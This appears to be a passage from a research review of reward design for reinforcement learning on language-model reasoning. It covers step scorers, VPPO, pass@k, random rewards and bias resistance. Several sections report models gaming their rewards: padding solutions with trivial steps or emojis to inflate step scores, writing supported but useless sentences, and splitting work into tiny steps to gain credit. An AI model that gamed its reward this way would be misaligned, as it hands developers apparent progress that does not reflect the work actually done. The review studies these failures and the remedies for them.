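The most direct way to score reasoning steps is to have people read a solution and mark each step as right or wrong. This is slow, and hard problems need expert readers, so developers usually train a model to do this using labelled steps. The scorer in *Save the Good Prefix* has 7 billion parameters and made each training step only about 10% slower.

A computer can also label the steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model continue from each step of a solution eight times, and labelled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. This test is lenient because the model can sometimes recover from a mistake. If it recovers from a particular mistake one time in ten, the mistaken step has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) of being labelled correct.

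Some methods skip the scorer and use the continuations directly. A method called VinePPO defines the advantage of a step as

success rate after the step − success rate before it.

Suppose six of eight continuations reach 77 when they start just before the model lists the primes below 20, but only one of eight does when they start after it has written a list without the 2. The advantage of that step is 1/8 − 6/8, or −0.625. The estimate needs no labels, but generating the continuations takes a lot of compute. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used three continuations at each point, and each round of training took about five times as long.

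The remaining option, a general-purpose language model as judge, needs no special training, but a model can learn to fool it.

### Choosing a solution and training a model

Much of the early enthusiasm for step scores came from using them to choose among finished solutions, which is easier than using them to train a model.

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using the school math problems in GSM8K. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labelling. Getting sound reasoning as well required step labels or a trained scorer that imitated those labels. Their best results cut the share of wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.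 These figures reflect both training and the use of a scorer to choose between solutions.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions and trained a scorer on them. For each of 500 MATH problems, the scorer picked one of 1,860 solutions. Its pick was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same, so the experiment did not test training that model with step scores.

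A scorer's rare mistakes do little harm when it ranks a fixed set of solutions, but a model trained on its scores can learn to trigger them, as Egashira and colleagues found with answer checkers.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists step scores among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek-AI found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to decide whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling did not scale. It also considered reward hacking inevitable with a trained scorer, and retraining the scorer would take more computing power and complicate the process. DeepSeek-AI still thought such scorers useful for ranking responses or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large training runs. The paper gives no figures for the attempt, so readers cannot tell which problem mattered most.

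### Collecting reward with easy steps

Gao and colleagues documented reward hacking in detail. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with Proximal Policy Optimization, basing the reward either on a check of the final answer alone or on that check combined with a trained reward model's score.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (released model) | 24.90% |
| Answer check | 30.58% |
| Answer check and a network that predicts correctness | 30.57% |
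| Answer check and raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Answer check and normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.66% |
| The same, after five passes | 12.36% |
| Answer check and clipped step scores | 30.30% |
| Answer check and delta step scores | 30.68% |
| Answer check and step scores with both changes | 31.44% |

The network that predicts correctness made no difference, presumably because the answer check already provided the same information more accurately. Rewarding the raw step scores badly harmed training. Each score was positive and below 1, so every additional step increased the total. When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji, and these still scored more than 0.1. The response earned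 146.42 in total, while a correct answer was worth 5.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η at 0.5, steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 receive rewards of 0, 0 and −0.2. Adding an easy step therefore no longer raises the total reward, and adding a bad one lowers it.

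The second remedy, delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets nothing because the answer check covers it. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and would do so however many steps followed. The rewards from the second step onwards likewise add up to that step's score, 0.8, so padding after a step cannot raise the total from that step onwards. The terms cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping, except that the first score remains in the total.

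Using both remedies raised accuracy by 0.86 points over the answer check alone. In tests on six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination beat the answer check on every measure but one. Two simpler remedies, a fixed deduction per step and a correction for length, were less reliable. When Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repetition, the padded version could still score higher than the original under either one.

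### Correct steps that add nothing

Even an accurate scorer can reward useless steps. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about a passage of text. When the answer was correct, each sentence of the chain of thought scored 1 if the passage supported it and −1 if not. The models learned to write sentences that the passage supported but that contributed nothing to the answer.

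Nie and colleagues responded with another penalty, this one for repetition. A program finds the earlier sentence most similar to the current one. If the two are nearly the same and the passage supports the current sentence, the model loses 0.2 for the first such repetition, 0.4 for the next, and so on until the sentence earns nothing. A distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average answer score of 62.3 on five benchmarks with the penalty and 61.1 without it. The score measures word overlap with the reference answer.

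Another part of their method mattered more. When the scorer finds an unsupported sentence, the trainer cuts the response off there and has the model continue again from the supported part. Training can then compare two responses that are identical up to that sentence. Without this, the answer score was 54.3, about the same as for an existing method that also scores steps. Training with a final-answer reward gave 38.7, but that is a weak baseline because the model had scored 44.9 before training. For Qwen3-1.7B, where the final-answer reward did not lower the score, the full method beat it by 3.8 points.

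Other researchers could not make step scores work at all. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of comparisons with other dishes. In the other, it must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. About half of the puzzles don't give enough information to reach an answer, and the model should say so.

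The experiments divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, line or explicit tags. The scores came from a judge model, from a comparison of intermediate values with the known correct ones, or from measures of the model's uncertainty. They were applied to the reasoning alone or mixed with the reward for the answer. None of these designs gave a useful signal for any of the models on either kind of puzzle.

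The comparison with known values is the most informative of these failures. It leaves little room for scoring errors, so unreliable scorers are probably not the only obstacle. But the paper gives no figures for these attempts, and the results might have been different with larger models.

### Penalising only what follows the first mistake

*Save the Good Prefix* uses the scorer's step scores only to find the first mistake in a wrong response. Its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), does not try to maximise them.

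The model numbers its steps, and the scorer gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first mistake. Every token in a correct response gets a value of 1. In a wrong response, tokens before the first mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The trainer averages the values within each response, averages these averages over the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's value.

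Suppose all four responses to a question are wrong, and their correct openings make up 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of their tokens. If each token in a correct opening gets a reward of 0.5 and every other token gets 0, the response averages are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the group average is 0.15. Subtracting the group average gives tokens in the correct openings an advantage of 0.35 and all the others −0.15. A final-answer reward would have given every token an advantage of zero.

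Now suppose three of the four responses are correct, and the fourth is correct for the first 40% of its text. The group average is 0.8, so tokens in the correct opening get −0.3 and later tokens get −0.8. VPPO still discourages the opening, though less than the text after it. For an instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues found it better to raise negative values for correct openings to zero.

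Liu and colleagues checked the scorer on 1,700 wrong solutions in which the position of the first mistake was known. It found the exact step in 63.2% of them. In 25.0% it flagged a step before the mistake, in 7.3% it flagged a step after it, and in 4.5% it found no mistake. They regard only the late detections as harmful, because those reward faulty steps. An early detection leaves some good steps without credit, as a final-answer reward would.

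The model still learned to exploit the method by splitting its work into many small steps, so that more of the text came before the first mistake. Liu and colleagues stopped most of this by withholding credit from the last part of each correct opening. They made that part as long as the question because that length worked best in their experiments.

The experiments compared VPPO with GRPO and with two other ways of using step scores. One mixes the average step score into the reward for the whole response. The other gives a wrong response partial credit for its share of correct steps. Both give the whole response a single score, so the correct steps before a mistake get the same advantage as the mistake itself. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per question.

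| Model | Before training | GRPO | Average step score | Share of correct steps | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO had the highest average for all three models, leading GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points. About two thirds of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain came from one small competition set, the February 2025 HMMT, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. On another benchmark, Minerva, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. VPPO also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the comparison with GRPO changes two things at once.

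The partial-credit baseline may be weaker than it looks. With the settings Liu and colleagues used, a wrong response always receives less than 0.0001, however many of its steps are correct. This partial credit can affect training only when every response in the group is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the tiny differences between responses.

VPPO also improved pass@128 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME by 2.5 to 6.6 points over GRPO. The model therefore did not raise its average by losing the ability to solve problems it could solve only occasionally.

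Liu and colleagues also analyse an idealised problem in which a model makes a series of H choices and few sequences of choices succeed. They prove that with a final-answer reward, the number of attempts the model needs grows roughly as 2^H, because it has to get a whole sequence right by chance. With credit for getting the early choices right, the number grows only about as fast as H, because the model can learn one choice at a time. The improvement in real training is far smaller, partly because real scorers place many mistakes at the wrong step.

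### Tying step scores to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the scorer estimates. Their method, conditional reward modelling, trains it to predict h_t, the probability that step t makes a correct answer unreachable, given that the response was still on course before that step. The probability that a response with T steps ends correctly is then

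S = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_T)

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h_t).

If three steps have h values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the estimated chance of a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 43%. The rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.69, so the third step receives most of the penalty. Their sum is −0.85, the logarithm of 0.43. A response therefore has a high total only if the scorer's estimate that its final answer is correct is also high. Because no reward can exceed zero, adding easy steps cannot raise the total, much as with Gao and colleagues' clipped scores.

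Zhang and colleagues derive these rewards from potential-based shaping, which normally leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee does not hold here because their potential is not zero at the end of a response, so the rewards do not cancel out. The model learns to raise the scorer's estimate of success, which helps only while the estimate is accurate.

This scorer and four others were trained on the same data. Each was then used to choose among finished solutions and to guide a search, in which the model writes several possible next steps and the scorer's ratings determine which to keep.

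| Test on MATH500 | Conditional scorer | Best other scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from 32 solutions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| Choosing from 128 solutions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 56.6% | 55.8% |
| Search with 100 samples, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.0% | 58.8% |
| Search with 100 samples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| Search with 100 samples, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 41.3% |

The advantage was clearest when the scorer guided a search with the Qwen mathematics models. It was small when the scorer chose among finished solutions. On another benchmark, GSM-Plus, a competing scorer often did slightly better.

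Zhang and colleagues also used the scorers for reinforcement learning without checking any answers. With other scorers, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Their own scorer was more robust, and the model trained with it performed about as well as one trained with an answer check. This method could be useful for questions that have no reference answer, but the result does not justify replacing an exact check where one is available.

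### When no response succeeds

Scores based on continuations can't distinguish good steps from bad ones if the model fails from every point in every response, because the success rate is then zero before and after each step, which makes every score zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh tested VinePPO, which scores individual steps, on a puzzle with ten chains of ten nodes that meet at a centre. The model gets a list of the connections and has to write out the path from the centre to a given end. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the puzzle, so training it with a final-answer reward didn't help. VinePPO and a method that encourages varied responses didn't help either. All of these methods worked on a smaller puzzle with three chains of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. On that puzzle, VinePPO needed fewer training rounds than the final-answer reward.

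A stronger model can write the continuations instead, so that some of them succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two stronger models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the large puzzles. With their continuations, 50% to 60% of the step scores were no longer zero, but the model being trained still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models were too different from the one being trained. A step that helps a stronger model finish a puzzle may not help a model that cannot carry out the remaining steps.

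Changing the training questions solved the problem. When half of them were puzzles with five chains of five nodes, a plain final-answer reward was enough for the model to learn the large puzzle too. Some easier puzzles did not help, because they taught strategies that failed on the large one. With two chains of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. With five chains of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. A mixture of all four sizes succeeded, so a developer does not have to know in advance which size is right.

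*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* reports similar results for the puzzles about dishes. With a final-answer reward, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half the puzzles. Training first on puzzles with five dishes instead of 15 raised overall accuracy to 94.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 97.1% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the smallest model still answered "Unknown" every time. The choice of easy puzzles again mattered, since the largest model failed completely when the first stage used eight dishes.

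The paper's own method adds a correct worked solution to each group of five sampled responses. If all five are wrong, the worked solution gets an advantage of 2.24 and each of the others gets −0.45, so the model still has something to learn from. Accuracy rose to 99.3% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only to 65.7% for the largest model and 60.6% for the smallest. The method needs a known solution to every training question. It also trains the model to imitate that solution, so the model no longer learns only from its own attempts.

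A result from August 2026 seems to contradict the finding that step scores fail on hard problems. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training and in 10.2% after training with a final-answer reward. In another run, a judge model also gave partial credit for reaching any of five known parts of the solution, and the success rate rose to 92.2%.

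Unlike a score based on continuations, this partial credit is available when every attempt fails. The judge can recognise a correct factorisation even if everything after it is wrong. But someone had to identify the five parts in advance, and the researchers trained and tested the model on the same problem. The result shows what accurate step scores can do, but it does not show how to obtain them for thousands of different questions.

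The model also started with a success rate of 3.9%, at which a group of 16 responses contains at least one correct answer 47% of the time. Clay and colleagues tested a starting success rate of zero by first fine-tuning the model to avoid the correct answer. With partial credit, that model's average reward rose to about 0.6 as it relearned parts of the solution, but it never solved the problem. Similarly, Li and Shi found that additional rewards in software repair made a model more active but hardly ever led to a fixed bug.

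Clay and colleagues conclude that a reward that is detailed and accurate enough can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. Their experiments support this for rare behaviour, but not for behaviour that is entirely absent. Their test of absent behaviour was also artificial, because fine-tuning had suppressed one particular answer, whereas the model in the path puzzle lacked the skill.

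VPPO's scorer also gives credit when every response fails, and it does not need a list of milestones for each question. However, Liu and colleagues trained on MATH questions, and the smaller base model could already solve 58.7% of a standard set of these. Nobody has yet shown that VPPO can get a model to start solving a kind of problem it never solved before.

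## Exploration and generalisation under different rewards

Supporters of minimal rewards expect a model to explore more widely when no rule restricts what it can try. A direct test would train the same model with and without a rule, then compare pass@k at large k. The format experiment in *SimpleRL-Zoo* came close, but Zeng and colleagues reported only accuracy and response length for it. Step scores have been compared with the minimal reward in this way, and the minimal reward did worse. VPPO had a higher pass@128 than GRPO with a final-answer reward. Most other studies compare a model trained on final answers with its base model, so they can show whether the minimal reward widens a model's abilities but not whether a penalty would have narrowed them.

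### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, allowing many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, most of the trained versions were the Llama and Qwen models released with *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which had learned from a reward for correctness alone. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but after tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models matched and then surpassed them on every benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter base model, given 128 attempts, solved about 9% more of the Minerva benchmark than its trained version. Tests on programming and image questions showed the same pattern.

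The results for individual problems explain how this happens. Training made the model almost certain to solve many problems it had previously solved only sometimes, but also increased the number it never solved. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model could solve almost no problems that its base model could not.

Lucky guesses could inflate these figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the AIME problems that the models solved least often. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had at least one for four of six.

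Sampling 32 responses per question during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a penalty for drifting from the reference copy left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This result shows that an extra term in the training objective can shrink the range of problems a model can solve without noticeably changing pass@1, although this penalty is not a rule about the reasoning.

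Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a base model's existing solutions more likely and adds no new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly reports that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Zeng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in experiments with the base model Mistral-Small-24B. Averaged over the 2024 AIME and the easier 2023 AMC, the trained version scored 13 to 30 points higher than the base model at values of k up to 128. They take this as strong evidence that training does more than reorder the model's responses. Yue and colleagues did not test Mistral-Small-24B, so the two groups do not disagree about any single model.

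### How both results can be true

Part of the difference probably comes from how badly Mistral-Small-24B answers questions before training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, it scored 31.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After training on about 8,000 mathematics problems, it scored 78.8%. Those problems can hardly have added that much information about other subjects, so the model presumably already contained many of the answers but failed to give them in a usable form.

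A model like that can show a large gap even at k = 128. Suppose a base model gives a usable answer in 5% of its attempts, and a tenth of those answers are correct. Its success rate is then 0.5%, and its pass@128 is 47%. If training makes every answer usable but still only a tenth of them are correct, the success rate rises to 10% and pass@128 to nearly 100%. That is a gain of 53 points without any improvement in mathematics. At k = 1,024 the base model reaches 99%, so the gap has almost closed. The real model was less extreme, since it solved 78.6% of GSM8K problems before training.

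Zeng and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, while Yue and colleagues used 0.6. A higher temperature makes a model pick less likely tokens more often, which probably hurts an untrained model more than a trained one.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that precedes it. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to checkpoints from that run. GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly to the base model. When the model was first fine-tuned on one worked solution per question, GRPO still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The direct runs included a format reward, so that reward did not stop these models from solving more problems.

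Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, limits exploration. This cannot fully explain the decline that Yue and colleagues saw, because the mathematics models in Yue's study also started from base models. Fine-tuning on worked examples does not always narrow a model. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on all roughly 23 solutions available for each question, pass@32 was higher than after reinforcement learning.

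Training length is another factor. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the same MATH questions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Questions that the model already got right at least seven times in eight took up 16% of the training at the start and 64% by the end.

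Their explanation is that pass@k saturates quickly. If a model solves a question in one of eight attempts, its success rate is around 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that question can barely raise its pass@256, but it still changes the parameters that the model uses for every other question. Training can raise pass@256 substantially only on questions where all eight attempts fail.

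When Chen and colleagues trained on those questions alone, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The questions would provide no training signal under GRPO, but here a wrong response scored −1, which presumably let training push the model away from its failed attempts. Even in ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though a larger number that it had solved no longer were. A model whose pass@256 falls has therefore lost more problems than it gained, but it may still have gained some. Because this run repeated one set of questions, it does not show what long training on a steady supply of new problems would do.

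Designers can also reward pass@k directly. Making a question's success probability p slightly higher then has a value of

k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

For k = 8, this weight is about 5.6 when the model solves the question 5% of the time and 0.06 when it solves it half the time, so the rarely solved question gets about 90 times as much weight. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a similar distinction, recommending that training concentrate probability on easy questions and preserve variety on borderline ones. A larger weight does not help with questions that never get a correct response, which *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes as the ones that most need new reasoning patterns.

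### Which reasoning patterns appear

A count of solved problems does not show how a model solved them. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for four patterns in responses to olympiad problems: verification, backtracking, enumeration and subgoal setting. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50% during training. In one response, the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, and tries another possibility.

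The same reward had different effects on other models. Enumeration and verification became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The two smallest Qwen models mainly learned to set subgoals. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models showed all these patterns before training, and their use of them changed little, although their accuracy improved. An older 7-billion-parameter Mistral model hardly developed any of the patterns, and some of its longer responses were gibberish in several languages.

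These labels are better evidence than a count of words like "wait", which stayed flat in DeepSeek-Math-7B while the labelled patterns became more common. But GPT-4o's prompt included an instruction to "actively identify and emphasize" helpful behaviour, so the absolute figures may be too high. The rise in Mistral-Small-24B may also be partly due to the base model writing little coherent reasoning.

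Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning reduced the model's use of enumeration, verification and backtracking. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, conventional solutions to mathematics problems for 100 or 500 steps, then trained it with final-answer rewards. The fine-tuned model started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the base model but ended with lower accuracy. The decline was larger after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100.

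They also tried a general collection of instructions and answers. The table shows the best results within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning steps beforehand | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 16.7% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 10.4% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 6.7% | 44.6% |
| 200 | 90.3% | 2.1% | 38.9% |
| 4,000 | 87.7% | 2.1% | 34.0% |

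The fine-tuned models' accuracy hardly fell on school problems but dropped to almost zero on competition problems. This supports DeepSeek-AI's hypothesis that human-style examples can limit what a model later discovers. However, the evidence concerns worked examples rather than penalties. The training run was also short, so the fine-tuned models might recover with longer training.

### The base model's own preferences

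Without the designer's rules, the base model's habits shape training instead, because training reinforces what the model already writes. In the pattern-selection model, a common pattern with above-average success can delay the spread of a better but rarer one for a long time. Experiments with random rewards show how much the base model's habits can affect training.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The share of its solutions written as code, which it could not run, rose from 65% to over 90%. This model is more accurate when it writes code, so writing it more often can raise the score. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

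Random rewards favour no response on average, so something else must determine which responses become more likely. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 in one update, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Behaviours that are already common can therefore increase more than rare ones.

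Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models completed 0% of the problems in a benchmark released after the Qwen model. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, only correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes Qwen's gains to memorised answers.

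Part of the gain also came from the prompt format. The base model scored higher on MATH-500 without the chat template used in training, and much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to that score.

Memorisation does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report such gains in Llama models too, and calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a useful signal. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards worked for Llama on only two kinds of task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, notes that the studies used different prompts, clipping and models, and describes the question as open.

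The most informative experiments since then used OLMo 2, whose developers publish checkpoints, or copies of the model saved throughout its training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints using newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. One checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training and the other from early in the next stage, which adds more mathematics and other selected material. Both learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. Nearly all of the later checkpoint's average gain came from a single run, which went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while its other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average.

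In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A somewhat later copy still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. The model had no problems to solve in either case, so training must have strengthened a general way of responding to mathematics prompts. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect is not confined to Qwen, but it depends heavily on chance and on what a model learned before reinforcement learning.

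Rewarding correct answers can overcome a base model's habit. In *Mirage or Method?*, it cut a measure of code use in Qwen2.5-7B from 89.1 to 12.4 on one benchmark, while random rewards raised the measure to 94.2 and rewarding format alone raised it to 96.7. Random rewards also increased code use in Qwen2.5-Math, so training does not always strengthen the habit that a working answer check would select.

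Many experiments on penalties used Qwen models and MATH-500, so these results affect how to interpret them. An improvement under a new reward rule may come from existing behaviours that almost any reward would have strengthened. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and running a random-reward baseline.

### Steering a model towards better patterns

Some designers try to correct the base model's preferences without adding a penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, found that a model's default reasoning pattern is often not the best one for a given problem. For each training problem, they sample eight responses under each of four instructions: solve it directly, reflect and verify, explore several solutions, or adapt the approach to the problem. They pick the instruction that produces the most correct answers, breaking ties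 by the shortest valid solution, and update the model only on that instruction's eight responses. They hide the instruction during the update so that the model learns to use the pattern unprompted.

Suppose the four instructions lead to 2, 5, 3 and 4 correct responses out of eight each. The trainer uses only the second group, comparing its five correct responses with its three wrong ones. If all eight responses under the chosen instruction are correct, the model learns nothing from them, as in ordinary GRPO.

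Four models improved by 0.8 to 3.2 points on average over four benchmarks. However, the method also removed the penalty for drift. With the penalty kept, the method beat ordinary GRPO by 2.9 points on one model (43.9% against 41.0%) and by only 0.4 on another (45.2% against 44.8%). Removing the penalty added about two points for both models.

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge solutions before training it to solve problems. They started from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and showed it solutions to mathematics problems, half of them correct. For the first 145 steps, the model earned a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether a solution's answer was right. For the next 105 steps, it solved problems with an ordinary final-answer reward. A second copy of the original model spent all 250 steps solving problems.

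On five mathematics benchmarks, the copy that judged first averaged 79.8%, against 76.1% for the other. Its responses were also much shorter (14,800 tokens against 23,400) and contained fewer words such as "but" and "wait", although no rule penalised length or hesitation. Judging alone did not have this effect on length. On the 2024 AIME, a model trained only to judge wrote 22,400 tokens per response, compared with 12,900 after both stages. Part of the advantage may come from extra data, since some of the judged solutions came from another model.

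### Harder problems, other subjects, other patterns

A model may apply what it has learned to harder problems, other subjects, or situations that need a different way of reasoning. The evidence on how rewards affect this is best for harder problems. Zeng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B only on school problems and the easiest MATH questions, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 19.4% to 39.6%. They did not repeat this with another reward, but the experiments on length and step scores compared rewards on hard tests. VPPO, trained on MATH questions, beat a final-answer reward on the AIME, while a static length penalty on each step lowered a model's score more on the 2024 AIME than on MATH-500. Adding a term to the final-answer reward can therefore help or hurt on harder problems, depending on what the term rewards.

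Most of the evidence on other subjects doesn't compare rewards. After training on mathematics with a correctness reward, all ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* improved their average scores on tests of general knowledge, science and instruction following. As with Mistral's MMLU score, some of this improvement may come from learning to give a usable answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of such gains comes from format.

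Duo and colleagues started from a model that they had already fine-tuned to reason at length, which makes this explanation less likely.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Final answers only | Judging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 63.0% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.6% | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 57.4% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
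| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 86.8% | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 84.6% | 83.6% | 86.8% |
| Average | 74.5% | 73.7% | 78.1% |

Training on mathematical answers alone slightly lowered the average outside mathematics, while judging first raised it. The number of steps was the same, but the task differed as well as the reward. Group Pattern Selection Optimization offers weaker evidence of transfer. Its four models gained an average of 2.1 points on GPQA after training on mathematics. But in the comparison with ordinary GRPO that kept the drift penalty, one of the two models gained 0.3 points and the other lost 1.4.

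In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest controlled comparison of rewards on unfamiliar subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B on questions about mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, each accompanied by a claim that most people choose a certain answer. The claim was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1. If the claim was wrong, a correct answer also earned a bonus, and following the claim incurred a penalty of the same size. If the claim was right, a correct answer earned no bonus, so the model could not gain by always agreeing, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. The reward also included a format term.

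The researchers tested the model on biology, computer science, economics and health. When they added a wrong claim, the model's accuracy was 70.1% before training and 83.3% after. The share of answers that stayed the same after the wrong claim was added rose from 63.6% to 80.0%. Without the bonus and penalties for handling claims, that share reached only 65.8%. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model did no better than before training.

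This rule differs from most intermediate penalties because it depends on the answer, not the chain of thought. The test questions had only two options. If the training questions did too, following a wrong claim was the same as answering wrongly, so the rule mainly gave more weight to questions with misleading claims. The mix of claims also mattered. A model trained only on wrong claims resisted them slightly better, but correct claims left only 71.2% of its answers unchanged, down from 90.4%.

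Other kinds of distraction test whether the model learned to reason in a general way or only to distrust majorities. The figures cover cases where the cue pointed to the wrong answer or where the correct option was in second place.

| Cue | Answers unchanged before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
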